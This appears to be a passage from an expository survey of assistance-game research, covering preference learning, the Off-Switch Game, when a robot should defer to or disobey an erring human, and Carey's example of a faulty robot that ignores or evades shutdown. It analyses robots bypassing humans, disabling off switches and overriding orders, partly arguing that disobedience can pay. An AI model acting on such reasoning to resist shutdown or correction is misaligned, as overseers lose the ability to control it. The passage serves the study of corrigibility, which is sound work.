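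The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose she tries the new tea once and from then on asks for whichever tea has been better on average. One time in five, that first cup is unpleasant, so she goes back to the ordinary tea and never asks for the new one again. The robot sees a consistent preference and keeps serving the ordinary tea, which gives her 0.3 fewer pleasant cups per serving on average.

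The remedy is for the robot to serve her most frequent request most of the time, but occasionally to serve each tea regardless of what she asks for, and to do this less and less often. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the average loss then shrinks to zero, as long as she asks most often for the tea with the best average so far.

Someone who learns poorly on her own can still be an excellent partner for a robot. Suppose she asks for the same tea after a pleasant cup and switches after an unpleasant one. She never settles on the best tea, so on her own she keeps losing enjoyment at a steady rate compared with always drinking the best one. But the robot can infer from each request whether she liked the last cup. It can therefore choose as well as if it had tasted the tea itself, and the pair can match the best possible learner.

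Robots were trained to help five kinds of learner in simulated bandit problems with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with the learner on her own.

| How the human learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
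| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal learner needed no help and did slightly worse with the robot because its training was imperfect. The other four always did better with a robot trained on the right model of how they learned, but three did worse with one trained on the assumption that they already knew their preferences. A robot trained to help someone who is still learning could also do harm if its model of that learning was wrong, though one trained to help someone who usually picks the best option so far improved the results of all four.

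The simulated learners follow simple rules that real people may not follow. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers more complex humans who dislike risk. The robot can see which class of reward each choice produces, so it has to learn how much the human values each class instead of which arm she likes.

### A robot that designs the choices

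The robot can also learn faster by changing the situation in which the human acts. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), a human who knows the objective plays repeated episodes with a robot that doesn't. The robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and learns from how the human responds after seeing it. For example, if the robot's job is to unlock doors, its policy determines the maze she walks through, and her routes through different mazes reveal different things about where she wants to go.

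Suppose she likes cake best and salad least, with values of 1 and 0, and the robot must estimate the value of soup. If it offers a choice between soup and salad, it learns only that soup is better. But it can offer a choice between soup for certain and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of cake and a 50 per cent chance of salad. If she takes the soup, its value is at least 0.5. If she then prefers a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of cake to the soup, the soup's value is at most 0.75. Each further offer can halve the remaining range.

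After each episode, the robot can rule out every reward function r under which her response π² to its policy π¹ would have been a mistake. The functions that remain satisfy

(P_{π¹,π²} − P_{π¹,b})(I − γP_{π¹,π²})⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b.

P gives the probabilities of moving between states, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix multiplied by r gives the long-term value of each state if she keeps to π², so the inequality means she could never gain by switching to action b for one step.

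The main theorem assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that the robot can create any environment for her. The robot then has at least one policy for which her response determines the reward function, except for its scale and a constant added to every reward, neither of which affects which policy is best. However, choosing that policy depends on the reward function the robot is trying to find. The robot can use the theorem to test a guess in a single episode, but it still needs a way to find the right guess.

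Better mazes don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a human who always chose what was worst for her would respond to every maze exactly like a rational human with the opposite values. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the human responds optimally.

Kleine Büning and colleagues propose a simple method for finding the reward function. The robot picks one at random from those that fit the human's responses so far, follows the best policy for it, watches her response and repeats. The robot's average loss shrinks to zero if she breaks ties at random and if every wrong guess that would lead to a bad policy can conflict with at least one of her best responses.

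A Boltzmann human makes planning harder, because the best policy for the robot to commit to may depend on where the episode starts. The robot also has to infer β along with the rewards. Kleine Büning and colleagues restrict the rewards to positive numbers that sum to one, but this doesn't determine their scale. Rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 1 produce the same choices as rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 with β = 2. This ambiguity is harmless here, since the same policy is best in both cases.

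Experiments tested the approach in random environments and in a 7-by-7 maze with three rewards. At each step in the maze, the robot unlocked two of the four doors around a cart, and the simulated human tried to move the cart through one. After a few episodes, the robot that varied its policy lost much less reward than one that learned from a single random policy. This was also true when the robot didn't know the human's β, which was 10. Further episodes in the same maze helped, though less than episodes in new mazes.

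The human in these tests knows the robot's whole policy before she moves. This assumption is reasonable for a maze she can see, but a cook can't see what her robot would do after every step she might take. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave the case where the human sees only the robot's actions to future work.

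## When a robot should defer to a human who makes errors

A robot that has watched someone for a while can still be wrong about what she wants, and she can still make a mistake in her next choice. The robot needs a rule for when to act on its own estimate and when to defer to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision.

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses her, such as disabling the off switch.

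If she allows an action of value U with probability π(U), the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Δ is the expected value of leaving the decision to the human, minus the value of the better alternative. The robot does best by deferring when Δ is positive.

A human who never makes a mistake allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Deferring to her therefore avoids all the harm the robot might do by acting at once and secures all the benefit it might lose by stopping. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

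Deferring to the human helps only if her decision depends on U, the action's value to her. If the robot treated her use of the off switch as a random event, deferring would amount to choosing at random between acting and stopping, which cannot have a higher expected value than the better of the two. A robot that is certain of U also has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will decide wrongly is a reason to bypass her.

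### Who is more likely to be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Deferring is worth 0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε, so

Δ = 0.6 − ε − 0.2 = 0.4 − ε.

Deferring is at least as good as acting when the human's probability of error, ε, is at most 0.4, which is the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, whoever is less likely to make a mistake should decide. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a similar version of the game, with one probability for what the human prefers and another for whether she acts rationally.

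Under Boltzmann choice, the human's error rate in this example is 1/(1 + e^β), so the limit on ε becomes a minimum for β.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if ε = 0.1 | Largest ε at which the robot should defer | Smallest β at which it should defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% | 2.20 |
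| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1% | 4.60 |

The cook who waited to show that she wanted soup had to meet the same minimum, because in both cases the human's choice has to outweigh the robot's starting odds.

If the action is worth +5 or −5, the limits on ε stay the same. A Boltzmann human with a given β errs less often at these stakes, so every minimum for β falls to a fifth of its value in the table.

### Uncertainty against error

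In most decisions the robot is also unsure how good or bad the action would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model its belief about U as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. A correction is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done by itself. Deferring therefore becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as her choices track U more closely. It becomes less attractive if she often overrules a robot that has strong reason to expect a good or bad result.

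For a Boltzmann human, the condition for deferring reduces to

β > 2|μ|/σ².

To see why, take μ to be positive and compare an action worth u with one worth −u. The robot's odds that a given action is the one worth u are e^(2μu/σ²), while the human's odds of judging it correctly are e^(βu). If β is above the threshold, 2μ/σ², the human is the better judge whatever the size of u. The table shows the case where μ is 1.

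| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ if β = 1 | β above which the robot should defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | −0.23 | 8 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.13 | 2 |
| 2 | 31% | +0.21 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40% | +1.01 | 0.125 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the top of this table with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not give the child an off switch.

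A designer could make a robot defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no action 0. If the action is good with probability 0.9 and the human errs 20 per cent of the time, acting is worth 0.8 on average and deferring 0.7. A robot designed to believe that the probability is only 0.6 would defer, losing an average of 0.1 per decision. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

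### Which mistakes she makes

A human may be more likely to block a good action than to allow a bad one, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this and for any belief the robot might have. Their result needs only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average benefit G if it is good, its average harm L if it is bad, the probability ε₊ that she blocks a good action and the probability ε₋ that she allows a bad one. Deferring beats acting when

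p · ε₊ · G < (1 − p) · (1 − ε₋) · L,

which means that the benefit she can be expected to block is smaller than the harm she can be expected to prevent. (The condition printed in the paper could never favour acting because of an error in its terms. The version here follows from the expected payoffs.)

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which rejecting a good option is much worse than approving a bad one. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and considers every value to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. The hotel is therefore good for her with probability 0.9, with an average benefit of 45 if it is good and an average harm of 5 if it is bad. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Deferring to an Alice who never errs has an expected value of 40.5, so her advice can add at most 0.5. If she makes both kinds of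 mistake equally often, Rob should book without asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Nearly all the loss comes from good hotels that she turns down. If she never turned down a good hotel, Rob should ask her even if she approved most of the bad ones.

If Rob is less confident and considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely, he should defer unless the human errs more than about 31 per cent of the time.

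The limit of 1.2 per cent assumes that Alice is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel as a barely acceptable one. A Boltzmann human makes most of her mistakes when the choice hardly matters to her. In Neth's example, she could be wrong almost 8 per cent of the time overall before Rob would do better by not asking. This makes deference more robust than the example suggests, provided that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

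### Learning her preferences before the decision

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as trying to minimise her own utility. This is an odd way to describe a person, but it gives the right payoffs when there are only two options, because the wrong choice is then always the worse one. A more serious criticism is that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

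In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the human first compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her preferences from these comparisons, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. Her judgements contain random errors that follow a bell curve. The robot would never have a reason to bypass her if she made no errors, but because she does, it defers only when its remaining uncertainty about her preferences is large enough compared with her errors.

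The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Three robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and differed little from each other. The first result follows directly from the theory, because a single estimate includes no measure of uncertainty. It matters in practice because many machine-learning systems produce only such estimates.

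Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who makes no random errors but can't tell two options apart if their values are too close. A robot that knows her preferences exactly should choose for her in those cases. If answering the robot takes effort, a robot that is certain of her preferences should never ask, even if she is perfectly rational.

### Orders that are better ignored

The same trade-off arises when the human gives orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers her preferences from her orders and then does what it estimates is best for her.

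The cook with β = 2 who values soup one unit more than salad orders soup 88 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot serves her the better dish just as often. A robot that has seen enough orders infers that she prefers soup and makes it even when she orders salad, so she always gets the better dish. If β is 1, obedience succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. The robot then has more to gain by disobeying, but it needs more orders to be sure which dish she prefers.

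Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the expected reward from the robot's own choice minus the expected reward from the action the human ordered. They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot's model is right and it acts on the average of its belief about the human's preferences. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. To do better than an obedient robot, a robot must sometimes disobey, and in the long run it follows orders only when they are the best ones.

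In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features, and had to infer the weight the human gave each feature. The human's choices followed a Boltzmann distribution with β = 0.5 (the paper gives this as 2, because its β measures noise). The robot gained more reward than an obedient robot and became less obedient as it learned. When the human was less rational, its eventual gain was larger but took longer to reach.

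### When the robot's model is wrong

Now suppose the cook wants soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, and never makes a mistake. If 70 per cent of days are cold, a robot that doesn't consider the weather will conclude that she prefers soup and treat her orders for salad as errors. It gets her meal right 70 per cent of the time, while an obedient robot always gets it right.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

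A wrong β did less damage to the maximum-likelihood robot, which has no prior beliefs about the human's preferences and acts on the ones that make her orders most probable. An error in β changes only the scale of this robot's estimate, so it chooses the same actions. A robot with a prior has to weigh her orders against it, and a wrong β distorts that weighting.

The maximum-likelihood robot can also test its own model. It follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Suppose the cook can ask for no salt, one pinch or two, and the robot assumes that each pinch adds the same amount of value, positive or negative. One pinch can then never be better than both alternatives, so the robot would ignore an order for it. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check how many it would have followed if each had been the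 first. If the share was too low, the robot concluded its model was missing something and obeyed from then on. This improved the results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them when it wasn't.

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this test would miss some errors. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a harmful one and always performs the harmful one. It sees the human order what looks like the same action every time, so it predicts her orders perfectly. Once the test is over, it does harm indefinitely.

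### A sign error

Carey's main example concerns a programming mistake. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of robots, a sign error turns the formula into 2 + 52θ, so they value the risky option at 2 or 54. These robots take the risky option whatever they learn about θ, because both values exceed 1.

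In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and θ takes the bad value, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect a loss whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but nothing the human could tell it about θ would make stopping look better.

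The theorems in favour of deference don't cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs are right apart from ordinary uncertainty. One objection is that the robot should also have considered the possibility of a sign error. Carey replies that a designer would have to anticipate everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is computationally intractable. The 10 per cent error rate is invented, so the example does not show how common such failures would be. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate over whether a robot's ability to disregard shutdown orders is "a feature" or "a bug".

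If the robot is built so that a shutdown order always overrides its choice, the human can order the safe option and switch off any robot that takes the other, earning 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it finds a way. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, in a robot that has some reason to keep the module.

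### An incentive is not a guarantee

A positive Δ gives the robot a reason to defer in one decision, but does not ensure that it will defer in the next, when the robot may be more confident or the human less reliable. Neth argues that the theory can't guarantee continued deference without implausible assumptions.

One assumption is that the robot always values information. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic robot could not be certain of doing it.

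Even a robot that values information may not defer, because it can listen to a person without letting her decide. If Alice's error rate is 2 per cent, deferring to her is worth 39.68. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth accepts that a robot is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken, if the robot's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from designers' mistakes about human preferences, and a designer who can't specify the right reward function probably can't specify the right prior beliefs either.

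The prior matters most when the possible harm is large. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 if it goes well and a loss of 50 if it goes badly. A robot that gives the bad outcome a probability of 1 per cent should defer unless the human errs more than about 34 per cent of the time. If the robot gives it a probability of 0.01 per cent, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. A robot that recognises a serious danger will therefore defer even to a human who errs often, while one that has overlooked the danger will defer only to a human who rarely errs. Neth adds that even rare failures to defer can matter, since one irreversible action could be catastrophic.

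Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this gap as a separate condition for deference.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what she has observed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. The robot learns from rewards when to ask, and it does not need to be uncertain about the human's objective to have an incentive to do so.

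*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem of a certain class. It proposes separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements. If obeying shutdown orders ranks above the task, the agent no longer weighs its confidence against the human's reliability, so it will also obey mistaken ones.
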